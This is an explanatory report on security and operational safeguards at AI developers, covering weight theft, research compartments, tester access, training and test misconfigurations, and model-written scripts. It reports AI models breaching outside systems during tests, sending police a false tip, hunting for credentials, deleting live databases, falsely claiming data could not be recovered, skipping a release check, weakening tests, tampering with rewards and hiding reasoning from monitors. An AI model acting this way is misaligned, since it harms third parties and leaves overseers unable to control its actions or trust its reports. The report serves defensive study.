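Limits on outgoing data make use of the large size of model weights. RAND suggests, as an example, that a system holding weights should release less than 1% of their size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is less than 10 gigabytes a year, so stealing all of it would take more than a century. But a thief may need less than the full model, because a compressed copy that keeps only four bits of each weight can still work well, and a quarter of some models' weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises developers to set the limit as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

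RAND's examples are not entirely consistent, however. It also suggests that an approved researcher might receive one gigabyte of output a month. That is 12 gigabytes a year, so a single researcher could exceed the 1% limit for a one-terabyte model. Fifty such researchers could take out 600 gigabytes a year, more than half the model. A developer should set the total first and then divide it among the people who need it.

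Some experts told RAND that such limits were extremely useful and hardly affected legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Both groups could be right about different researchers. Someone who needs only a table of test scores would never notice the limit, but someone who exports records of a model's internal activity could quickly use up a month's allowance. Frequent requests for exemptions show that the limit does not suit the work. Exemptions without an end date are more dangerous, because they leave a permanent route for copying the model.

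### Research secrets

Limits on data do little to protect research secrets, since a valuable idea may fit into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism, an idea central to today's language models, which could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

Because nobody can lock such knowledge in one place, they recommend dividing it into compartments so that no single person knows everything. They too describe five levels. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 introduces formal compartments, each with its own list of members and confidentiality agreement, and staff receive privileged access only when they need it. At level 4, two people must be present or agree before anyone can open the most sensitive material, and staff must take holidays and rotate duties so that a replacement has a chance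 to notice anything odd. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments.

All this disrupts research more than protecting weights does, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly accepted that the strongest measures were expensive but necessary against capable attackers. They disagreed over whether protecting a particular company's secrets was worth the disruption.

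By 2025, OpenAI was "tenting" sensitive projects, including its 2024 o1 model, so that only staff formally admitted to a project could see or discuss it. According to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, the practice frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

Compartments fail when information passes between them unnoticed, often through ordinary office tools. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, according to a Reuters report in NDTV. The company said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to all staff, so the details had evidently been available to every employee too. Internal AI assistants are a newer risk, because one with broad access to the company's code may show users material from compartments they do not belong to. Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly used such a tool to look up executives' plans. A security team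 can check for this problem by using an ordinary employee's account to ask the assistant about a secret project.

### Access for outside testers

Outside testers may need some of the same dangerous permissions as employees, but they work for another organisation and often on its computers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, matches six kinds of access with seven security risks. The access ranges from sending a model questions to examining its internals or using the computers it runs on. The risks include theft, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after it should have ended.

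The study recommends the same principles for testers as for staff, including least privilege and time-limited access. It also assigns each safeguard to the developer, the tester or both, which is useful because neither can apply them all alone. For example, a developer can make an access key expire, but only the testing firm can stop its employees from sharing it. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used access that Anthropic had given to a contractor to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release in April 2026.

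Giving testers too little access is also a mistake. Hurel and colleagues describe developers restricting access for security reasons, which leaves testers without the information they need to do their job. RAND's strictest advice would make this worse. The fullest kind of evaluation, known as white-box, includes access to the weights, but RAND would never allow a third party to have that access at SL4. One compromise is for testers to send their code to the developer, who runs it on the weights and returns the results. The testers then have to trust the developer to run the code unaltered, which weakens the independence they were hired for.

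Most tests need much less access than this. The developer can give each tester a named account, restrict it to one version of the model, and set it to expire when the test ends. If the account still works a week later, or a whole firm shares one key, the developer has lost track of who is using its model.

### Where developers stood in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap* judged that leading developers had reached roughly SL3, with a few measures from SL4. It said that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described limits on outgoing data and a system that runs only approved programs. The company enforced the data limits through its network, not in hardware as RAND asks.

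That estimate is too generous for insiders. A developer at SL3 should be able to stop them, but Anthropic has stated that its similarly named but separate safeguards for more capable models, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), do not cover sophisticated insiders. These safeguards may still hinder an opportunist or catch a careless employee, but Anthropic does not claim they would stop a skilled engineer who knows the systems, and such a person could do the most damage. Anthropic has since reduced standing access, which helps because fewer accounts can now reach the weights.

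OpenAI tightened its controls after the incident in its 2026 cybersecurity tests. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced work on monitoring and containment at all stages of training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was restricting network access and permissions across its research systems and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in the meantime.

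If Reuters' sources are right about how much staff could read in the main code repository, OpenAI had a lot of access to restrict. The repository's density and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them, according to the report carried by NDTV. Much of the research documentation was also on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI says it had restricted access to sensitive work, and one of the sources agreed. The company also says much of that work is in separate repositories. Another person familiar with the matter said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

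The sources are anonymous and the company is defending its reputation, so neither account is conclusive. The number of people who can open the restricted repositories would be more informative than either account.

In November OpenAI announced another "internal security sprint", in which researchers from the startup Cathedral Systems will test its defences, according to a post reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. OpenAI will learn more about what outside hackers could do than about what insiders could do unless it also gives the researchers ordinary employee accounts, as RAND recommends for security tests at SL3.

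Competition is the main argument against going further. Will DePue is probably right that it makes AI leaders put speed before security, since a company that spends months rebuilding its research systems may release its next model after a rival does. But some controls slow research much less than others. Counting who has access, removing old permissions and naming people in logs take very little of researchers' time, whereas strict compartments and long approval queues take a lot. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with internal models that are riskier than anything the company has released, which would confine the slowest controls to a few projects. A theft can also destroy a lead gained by moving fast. And OpenAI did pause its largest planned run in August, so companies can evidently accept some delay despite competition, at least after a serious incident.

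## Mistakes in setting up training and testing

A fully authorised engineer can still start a training or test run with a mistake in it. Training pushes a model towards whatever the code rewards, and a model being tested can reach whatever the network allows, regardless of what the operator intended. Ordinary software often crashes or prints an error when a setting is wrong, but a training run usually continues and produces a model, so a small mistake can become a safety failure before anyone looks at the result.

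### A reversed sign at OpenAI

In an early case from 2019, OpenAI was training GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes the method. Paid labellers read an excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the best. A second model, called a reward model, learned from these choices to predict which text people would prefer. Its ratings were the score that GPT-2 was trained to raise.

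A model that chases such a score with nothing to restrain it soon writes nonsense that happens to score well. In one experiment without a restraint, GPT-2 produced strings such as "easily easily easily". The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty that grew as the text drifted away from what the original GPT-2 would have written. The score for a continuation *y* of an excerpt *x* was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

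Here *r* is the reward model's rating, π is the probability that the model in training gives to the continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing all of R would normally produce gibberish, because the model would also be rewarded for drifting away from natural language. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting, and the two reversals cancelled out for that term. GPT-2 was now maximising −r − β log(π/ρ), so it sought the lowest possible ratings while still writing fluent English. Labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful, and GPT-2 quickly learned to write nothing else, whatever excerpt it was given.

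The researchers were asleep while this happened and discovered it only when training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which any assembly-line worker can pull to stop the line, so that any labeller could halt a training run. The labelling system sent out an excerpt with four continuations and accepted only the number of the chosen one, so a labeller who received four obscene options could only pick the least bad. Careful labelling would not have helped either, because with the sign reversed, a more accurate reward model makes GPT-2 better at producing the text people most dislike.

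Letting labellers stop a training run would also cause some false alarms. The task was so ambiguous that even the researchers agreed on the best of four continuations only about 60% of the time. But a model that answers every excerpt with explicit text is easy to spot, and a developer could reduce false alarms by requiring reports from two or three labellers before the run stops.

### Accidental training on a model's reasoning

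Anthropic made a mistake in 2026 that was harder to see, and it had made similar ones before. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, disclosed that the code that scores the model's work had access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task) for Mythos Preview.

The error affected three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It also affected the training of two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have made the model somewhat better at keeping things out of its visible reasoning. On one test of that ability, the success rate in cases with long reasoning rose from about zero to about 3.8%. The increase is small, and a more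 capable model might have shown it without the error. Still, safety staff read a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent, and the error gave them less reason to trust what they read.

In its August account, Anthropic traced the leak to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training environments, but did not say what first alerted staff to it. While looking for the cause, the company found other faults, which had built up as the code grew messier. By the spring it was producing new environments faster than its systems could check them.

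Alex Mallen and Ryan Greenblatt, AI safety researchers at Redwood Research, criticised Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought). They pointed out that an earlier, separate error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to scoring in less than 0.01% of samples, near the end of training. The reasoning of the older Opus 4 had also been open to scoring, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. They thought Anthropic should have reworked its process after the first technical error. They guessed that many teams were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking that none of these exposed the reasoning.

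They also thought a quick check would have caught the larger error. Someone could have read 100 random samples of exactly what the scoring code received. If 8% of samples contain the reasoning, the chance of finding at least one among 100 is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. The same audit would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding the earlier error, and a 95% chance would have required about 30,000 samples. For rare faults, Redwood Research proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a recorded episode and checks whether the score changes. If it does, the scoring code has access to the reasoning. Mallen and Greenblatt estimated that one person would have needed a few hours to notice the error and a couple of weeks to build a fairly reliable process.

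These are outsiders' estimates. The critics acknowledged that a developer may have no representative sample of its environments before the first large run, and that the person reading the samples has to know that the reasoning should not be there. They praised Anthropic for disclosing the errors. They did not take the errors as typical of its safety work, because its risk assessment relied little on reading the model's reasoning.

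Anthropic did not mention this criticism in August, but the changes it described go well beyond a sample audit. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. The owners of environments used the pause to test and repair them, and each repaired environment had to pass a rebuilt review before it could enter another run. Rewards and environments must now follow an agreed specification, and new technical barriers make it harder to expose the reasoning by accident. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for various faults. That high proportion supports the critics' view that the process was at fault and not just one team. In the April report, Anthropic admitted that its errors reflected a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models.

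To test how much harm flawed training environments can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones that had rewarded cheating in an actual run or that a review had found could be cheated. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward to get a higher score. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models misbehaved to the same degree. An ordinary run mixes flawed environments with many sound ones, so the effect should be weaker there. But the experiment is good evidence that a badly written scoring rule can change a model's behaviour far outside the task it was written for.

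### Test environments left open to the internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that models being tested had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations' systems. The tests were hacking exercises against fictional targets, in environments built by the Israeli company Irregular. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

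Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the machines in the exercise were connected. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and said neither company had known about the connection. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later said that the isolation controls were not configured for those tests and that his company fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

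Other choices made the open connection more dangerous. The instructions set no limits on where the models could look for the target. In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Anthropic admitted it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration itself. It watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it only ran automated reviews of a sample of the records afterwards.

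Nobody noticed the incidents as they happened. Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, an incident in its own tests (covered in a later section). Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted all cybersecurity tests that day. By 24 July it had identified the three incidents, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything.

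The first review also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found it in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, in a set that the original search had overlooked. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Because a first review can miss cases, its count should be treated as a minimum. The January exercise had become impossible to complete, and the model tried eight times to leave it but could not, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. A proper set-up therefore also includes a working exit.

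In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September it withdrew part of that description because it had concluded that the models had also reasoned badly and acted recklessly. It still believed that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Operators preparing a test can make sure that the connection is closed, even though they cannot retrain the model.

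Other developers had used the same supplier. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who keeps a public list of such cases, quotes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had let one of its models onto the internet. OpenAI reported a similar case in the same week of August. In September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May during tests run by Irregular. Google had known since July but had not thought it needed to disclose the incidents, because the model stopped each time and did no harm. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case came from the same fault as Anthropic's, according to Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*.

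Apparently none of these developers had tested the isolation in a way that would have revealed the open connection. A mistake at a shared supplier can therefore affect most of the industry at once. Irregular published its own review in August but did not give the total number of incidents. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) quotes a security researcher, Alan Woodward, who accused the company of wording the review so that several break-ins sounded like one. A total would have helped Irregular's customers judge whether they had found all the incidents that involved them.

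Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Testers must verify that the test environment is isolated before every test. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, because a model that cannot complete an exercise tends to look for another way to complete it. Testers must write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left the connection open, the claim misleads the model, but the instruction still applies.

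In October Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after finding more cases in which models had acted on real websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that a model submitted a real government form after the practice copy either failed to load or was closed by accident. Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but whoever wrote them had not thought to prohibit submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic found it on 28 September, more than two months after the model sent it, and the police department called the delay unacceptable.

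Anthropic considers the real-world effects of these cases minimal. Its new blocking tools stopped all of the reported cases in testing, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. That is a weak test because staff already knew what those cases looked like.

### A check before each run

A short check before the run or early in it could have found each of the main faults. Such a check would cover what the network can reach, how the reward scores known outputs, what happens in a trial run, and who is monitoring the run.

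To check that the network is isolated, the operator tries to connect from inside the environment to an outside address that the developer controls. The attempt should fail. The operator should repeat the test on every machine the model can use, since in Anthropic's cases the exercise machines themselves had the open connection. Running the test once from a machine with internet access also helps, because a broken test would fail to connect even if the environment were not isolated.

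Some tests are designed to use the internet. For these, the operator compares what the environment can reach with a written list of what it should reach, and also asks whether the test needs the access at all, because the comparison alone would not flag access that was planned. In July 2026, for example, the British government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access during cybersecurity tests and found 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts, according to the paper that Willison quotes.

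Staff can test the reward by running the scoring code on a few outputs they already know to be good or bad and confirming that the good ones score higher. They should check the final number that training receives, because a test of the reward model alone would have missed the fault at OpenAI. That model had learned the labellers' preferences correctly, and the fault was in how the code used its ratings.

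The set of examples should include some difficult ones. When Anthropic tested its training monitors on realistic examples of cheating, they caught about 90%. They did not reliably catch one in which a wrong answer was stated so confidently that an automatic grader accepted it. The set should also include the same answer twice, with different reasoning, and both versions should receive the same score.

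For the trial run, the operator starts a small part of the job, stops it, and reads samples of the model's output and of exactly what the scoring code received. The samples have to come from every kind of task, because Anthropic's leak affected only three kinds. A trial is good at finding common faults but often misses rare ones. In Anthropic's July review, only six of 141,006 test runs had led to an incident, or about one in 23,500, so a trial of a few dozen runs would almost certainly have looked normal.

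Finally, the operator writes down who is watching the run at each hour, including at night, and who may stop it without asking anyone else. If an outside company provides the environment, one named person should also be responsible for its isolation. Otherwise each side can assume that the other has dealt with it. The runs behind Anthropic's incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough for someone on duty to intervene. A later section covers when that person must stop a run.

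| Check | Reversed sign (2019) | Exposed reasoning (2026) | Open connection (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | No | No | Yes, before the test began |
| Reward on known outputs | Yes, if staff looked at the final score | Yes, if they changed the reasoning and kept the answer | No |
| Trial run | Yes, after reading a few samples | Yes, if someone read what the scoring code received | Unlikely |
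| Named watcher who may stop the run | Yes, though only after training had begun | Unlikely, as the model's output would have looked normal | Perhaps in time to limit the harm |

The table was compiled with hindsight, and nobody has measured how many faults such a check would catch in practice. Anthropic already evaluated its environments before training Mythos Preview, and it found and fixed numerous problems but missed others. The check will also miss any fault that nobody has thought to look for.

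Operators who have to go through the checklist by hand before thousands of runs will soon tick the boxes without checking properly. A developer can automate the network and reward tests and block a run if either fails, so that people have time to read the trial samples. Someone other than the person who configured the run should read them, because anyone who misunderstood a setting is likely to misread its effects. The tests also have to run again after every code change, even one that seems harmless, since OpenAI's bug came from reorganising code that had presumably worked previously.

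If the check has not blocked a run for months, the runs may be free of faults or the check may have stopped working. A manager can find out which by planting a fault, such as a reversed sign, in a small, inconsequential experiment and seeing whether the run still starts.

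## Running scripts and code written by a model

A pre-run check covers planned training and test jobs, but insiders also run a lot of smaller code without one. They plot results, convert files and clear out old data, often with a script that a model has just written. Such a script can change or delete anything that the person running it can, even if it was meant only for their own use.

### What a script can do once it starts

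A script is a text file of commands that a computer carries out in order. When an operator runs one, the operating system checks whether the operator's account has permission for each action. It does not check who wrote the commands or whether the operator has read them. A script meant only to draw graphs can therefore delete a shared folder of checkpoints if the operator's account has permission to delete it.

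The script can often get into other systems as well. Programmers usually store the passwords, access keys and login tokens for databases and clusters (large groups of linked computers) on their machines, where most programs they start can read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post about the company's coding agent, describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task. Without asking, it began to search the machine's settings for other tokens, which the engineer might have had for different work.

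Scripts can also bring in code that the operator has never seen. Many install packages, which are ready-made software from public libraries, and a package runs with the same permissions as the script. Someone reading the script sees only the package's name. OWASP, an organisation that publishes free guidance on software security, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that models frequently suggest packages that do not exist, and that attackers register malicious packages under those names. Checking a script therefore includes looking up any unfamiliar packages it installs.

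Logs normally record a script's actions under the operator's account. If the script deletes a colleague's data, investigators will start with the operator, who may not know that it touched those files. Agents make it harder to trace what happened, because one instruction can lead to hundreds of commands. According to OWASP, many developers let agents proceed without confirming each command. All the commands then appear under the developer's name, unless the agent has its own account.

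### Model files that run code

Opening some model files can run code, just as running a script does. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides model file formats into data-based and code-based. A data-based file holds numbers and labels that a program reads into memory, while a code-based file holds instructions for rebuilding the model, which the program carries out when it opens the file. Those instructions can call other functions on the computer, so anyone who can alter the file may be able to run commands with the permissions of whoever opens it.

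The best-known code-based format is Pickle, which can save almost any object in the programming language Python. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public library of models, developed Safetensors as a safer alternative. A Safetensors file contains a short description of the model's tables of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. It has no instructions for the computer to run. Safetensors is now the library's default format, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

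Pickle is still in use. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found Pickle files in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Most of these files are presumably harmless. Scanners can check a file for dangerous instructions before anyone opens it, but they raise many false alarms. In the researchers' test, the scanner that Hugging Face uses wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, often enough that people may start to ignore its warnings.

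PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, made its loading command stricter in version 2.6, so that by default it accepts only numbers and a short list of approved object types. In *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki cited the ByteDance intern's alleged tampering with checkpoints as an example of the danger. The documentation for PyTorch's *torch.load* still warns, "Never load data from an untrusted source." The warning is justified because the stricter loader has had faults too. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one that could have let a malicious file run code.

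An operator can also turn the restriction off with a single setting, and a model may well suggest doing so when the operator pastes in an error message. If the restriction blocks a file, the operator should ask for a Safetensors version or open the file in a sandbox. A developer can require Safetensors for the weights in its internal checkpoints, so that opening a colleague's weights never runs code. Some models also come with their own program files. Operators have to treat these like any other script, because a safe format for the weights doesn't make them safe.

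### Mishaps at Replit, Amazon, Meta and Anthropic

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The deletion happened during a freeze on all changes, and SaaStr recounts that Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The warnings had no technical effect because the agent still had permission to alter the database. Lemkin had also not realised that the version he was experimenting on and the live version shared a database.

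The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the earlier data, but he tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced separate databases for development and live use, better recovery tools, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Under Replit's current design, the agent's sessions connect to the development database and the published app uses another, which is a much better safeguard than one more warning to the agent would have been.

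In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let its Kiro coding agent make changes to a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption, according to people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator, with the same permissions, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that such changes normally require.

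Amazon replied that user error, not AI, caused the outage. It said someone had misconfigured a role, a named set of permissions, and that the same could happen with any developer tool or manual change. Only one service, which customers use to track their costs, went down in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. In a statement to Reuters, carried by The Standard, Amazon called the event brief but did not say how long it lasted. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems customers depend on. The *Financial Times* reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon says the claim that this affected AWS is entirely false.

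In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a question from an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong, and an employee who followed it exposed sensitive company and user data to staff who weren't authorised to see it. According to Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, the exposure lasted almost two hours and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Meta confirmed the incident to The Information but said that "no user data was mishandled".

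A Meta spokesperson said that the agent had only answered a question, that a label identified it as a bot, and that the engineer could have avoided the problem by knowing better or doing "other checks". But a company should not depend on every engineer knowing better. Evidently, one person's action could open sensitive data to colleagues without being blocked automatically or needing a second approval. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* adds that Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified problems, and that a source knew of no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

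Amazon had a similar case in its online shop. It said in a March 2026 statement that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that its systems had let the mistake spread further than they should have, and that none of the recent outages involved AI-written code. The *Financial Times* had seen two versions of an internal document about those outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone removed the phrase before the meeting to discuss them, according to Fortune (2026). The removal could have been a correction or an attempt to play the problem down. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) also describes reports, denied by Amazon, that the company would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

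Anthropic keeps an internal log of its coding agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a program's code) from a remote server. Others uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal cluster and tried to restructure a live database. In an example Anthropic adapted from the log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In another, a safety check blocked a software release, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

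Anthropic does not give the number of these incidents or the damage they did, so the log is evidence of how agents go wrong but not of how often. The obvious remedy for the skipped check is to require someone else's permission to bypass checks on shared systems. If an operator can switch off a check with one option, the operator's agent can too.

### Permission errors or a new risk?

Amazon's explanation of the Kiro incident is correct but incomplete. An agent without permission to delete the environment could not have deleted it, and an engineer with the same role could have deleted it by hand. Similarly, separate databases would have saved the data at Replit whatever the agent did. Peer review, one of Amazon's new safeguards, is a sensible response to human mistakes too, although The Decoder finds the safeguards hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of user error. However, Amazon blames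 the user for a gap in its own controls, which let a destructive change through without a second approval.

People also introduce many of the faults in code that they write with agents. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) found at least one sign of a security weakness in 38.9% of 4,022 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that coding agents had generated. That figure alone does not show that agents write less secure code than people do. Human collaborators had introduced 67.6% of the genuine passwords and keys that leaked into the code. Automated and human review together failed to catch 81.1% of these before the changes were added to the program, so an operator should not count on a later reviewer to find a key that a script exposes.

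But a permission error doesn't explain why an agent chooses to delete something. An engineer who can delete a whole environment will usually look for a smaller repair first, which is part of why companies can give experienced staff broad permissions. The same permissions may be dangerous when given to an agent that uses all of them. Anthropic describes its logged incidents as overeager behaviour, in which the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. This behaviour is hard to catch because each step looks like reasonable problem-solving.

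Written instructions also control a model less reliably than they control most colleagues. Few contractors would delete a client's database after eleven warnings. The agent later said it had "panicked", but this is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can explain its actions plausibly without any reliable record of why it took them.

The Meta and Amazon shop incidents do not fit either side of the argument well. In both, an employee acted on bad advice using their own permissions, so narrowing the agent's permissions would not have prevented the mistake. Amazon stresses that no AI-written code was involved, but this matters little to an operator, because a command does the same thing whether it is copied from a model's answer or run as part of a model's script.

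Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. To settle that question, a company would have to compare the rate of mistakes per change with and without agents, and a handful of incidents is not enough to do that. On present evidence, permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do, and agents affect which mistakes are likely. A developer should therefore narrow permissions first, since this limits the damage from both people and agents, and then give an agent less access than the engineer who uses it.

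### A procedure for model-written code

The operator first decides whether the code needs to be run, then reads it and writes down what it will change. The operator then uses a sandbox with limited credentials, does a trial run that changes nothing, and gets a second person's approval for anything irreversible. The operator also keeps a record of the change and a way to undo it.

Operators often do not need to run code, because an existing tool may do the job or the fact they want may already be in a file. Before acting on a model's advice to change a system, an operator can ask the team that runs it whether the advice is right. Asking might have prevented the Amazon shop incident, because the team that runs a system is more likely than an engineer elsewhere to know that its wiki page is out of date.

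If the code is worth running, the operator reads it and writes a sentence or two on which files it will change or delete, which accounts it will use, what it will contact and what it will install. The operator must base this statement on the code, not on the model's summary. OWASP warns that agents routinely change files outside the task, and that reviewers miss these changes because they concentrate on what they asked for. An operator who cannot write the statement should ask for a simpler script or a colleague's help.

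Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits for agents in advance, planned with them, watched them work and reviewed the results. But they found the agents' code difficult to review, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is risky if the agent could edit the tests because, according to OWASP, agents sometimes delete failing tests or weaken them until they pass. Someone other than the agent should write the important tests, and the agent's account should not be able to change them.

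The script then runs in a sandbox, following the rule of least privilege. It should have its own account, because it could find stored keys in the operator's. OWASP recommends credentials that last only for the task, and no network access unless the task requires it. If the script needs a package, it can get one from a list that the security team has approved. With a separate account, the log can also record both the script and the person who started it.

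Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability requires configuration. Operators who must build one for every small script will stop doing so. A platform team can solve much of this problem by providing a standard sandbox that starts with one command and has copies of common data, so that the safe method is also the quickest.

In a dry run, the script lists the changes it would make but does not make them. The operator compares this list with the written statement, and any difference is a reason to stop. Many scripts have a dry-run option, but the model that wrote the script probably wrote that option too, and it may contain a mistake. Using a read-only account for the dry run is safer, because the script then cannot change anything even if the option is faulty.

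A second person should review any script that deletes data, changes who can see it or alters a live system. Access changes are included because an administrator can withdraw access after an exposure like Meta's, but people will already have read the data. The reviewer should receive the code, the statement and the dry-run list, and should preferably be the owner of whatever the script will change. Anthropic now has another model screen its coding agent's riskier actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes the wider use of this screening, which the company says does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

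Before the real run, the operator saves the exact code, the name of the model that wrote it, the approval and the dry-run list. They also make a backup and restore part of it as a test. Lemkin nearly gave up on recoverable data because he had only the agent's claim that recovery was impossible. The script's account must not be able to delete the backup, or one mistake could destroy both the data and the backup.

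### How much checking a script needs

People won't follow the full procedure every time they plot a graph, so the amount of checking should depend on whose work the script can affect, whether anyone can undo the effect, and how soon someone would notice it.

| Script | What it should be able to reach | Checks before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plots a results file | A copy of that file, with no network | A quick read |
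| Converts a downloaded model | The download and an empty output folder | A full read, a look at any packages, restricted loading in the sandbox |
| Deletes or moves shared files | Only the folders in the written statement | A read-only dry run, approval from the files' owner, a tested backup |
| Changes training infrastructure | A test copy, until reviewers approve the change | All the checks for shared files, review by the team that owns the code, independent tests and a small trial run |

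The plotting script needs little checking only because the sandbox limits what it can access. If it ran under a senior engineer's own account, it could delete checkpoints or use stored keys, so the fact that it only draws a graph is not a good reason to skip the sandbox.

Changes to training infrastructure deserve the most care, partly because their effects can stay hidden. The effects of OpenAI's reversed sign, for example, went unnoticed until training had finished. If a change is urgent, such as when a large run has stopped at night, the operator can fix only the immediate fault and leave tidier repairs until morning. The backup and the second person are still worth keeping under time pressure, since people make more mistakes when they hurry.

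### One script, from request to deletion

Suppose a researcher is running out of storage and asks a model for a script that deletes old checkpoints from three finished experiments. The model writes a 60-line script that searches a shared folder for names with the same prefix as the researcher's project, opens each checkpoint to find its date, and permanently deletes those older than 30 days. The script also installs a package to display a progress bar. If the researcher ran it straight away under their own account, it would delete 212 checkpoints, only 60 of them from the three experiments.

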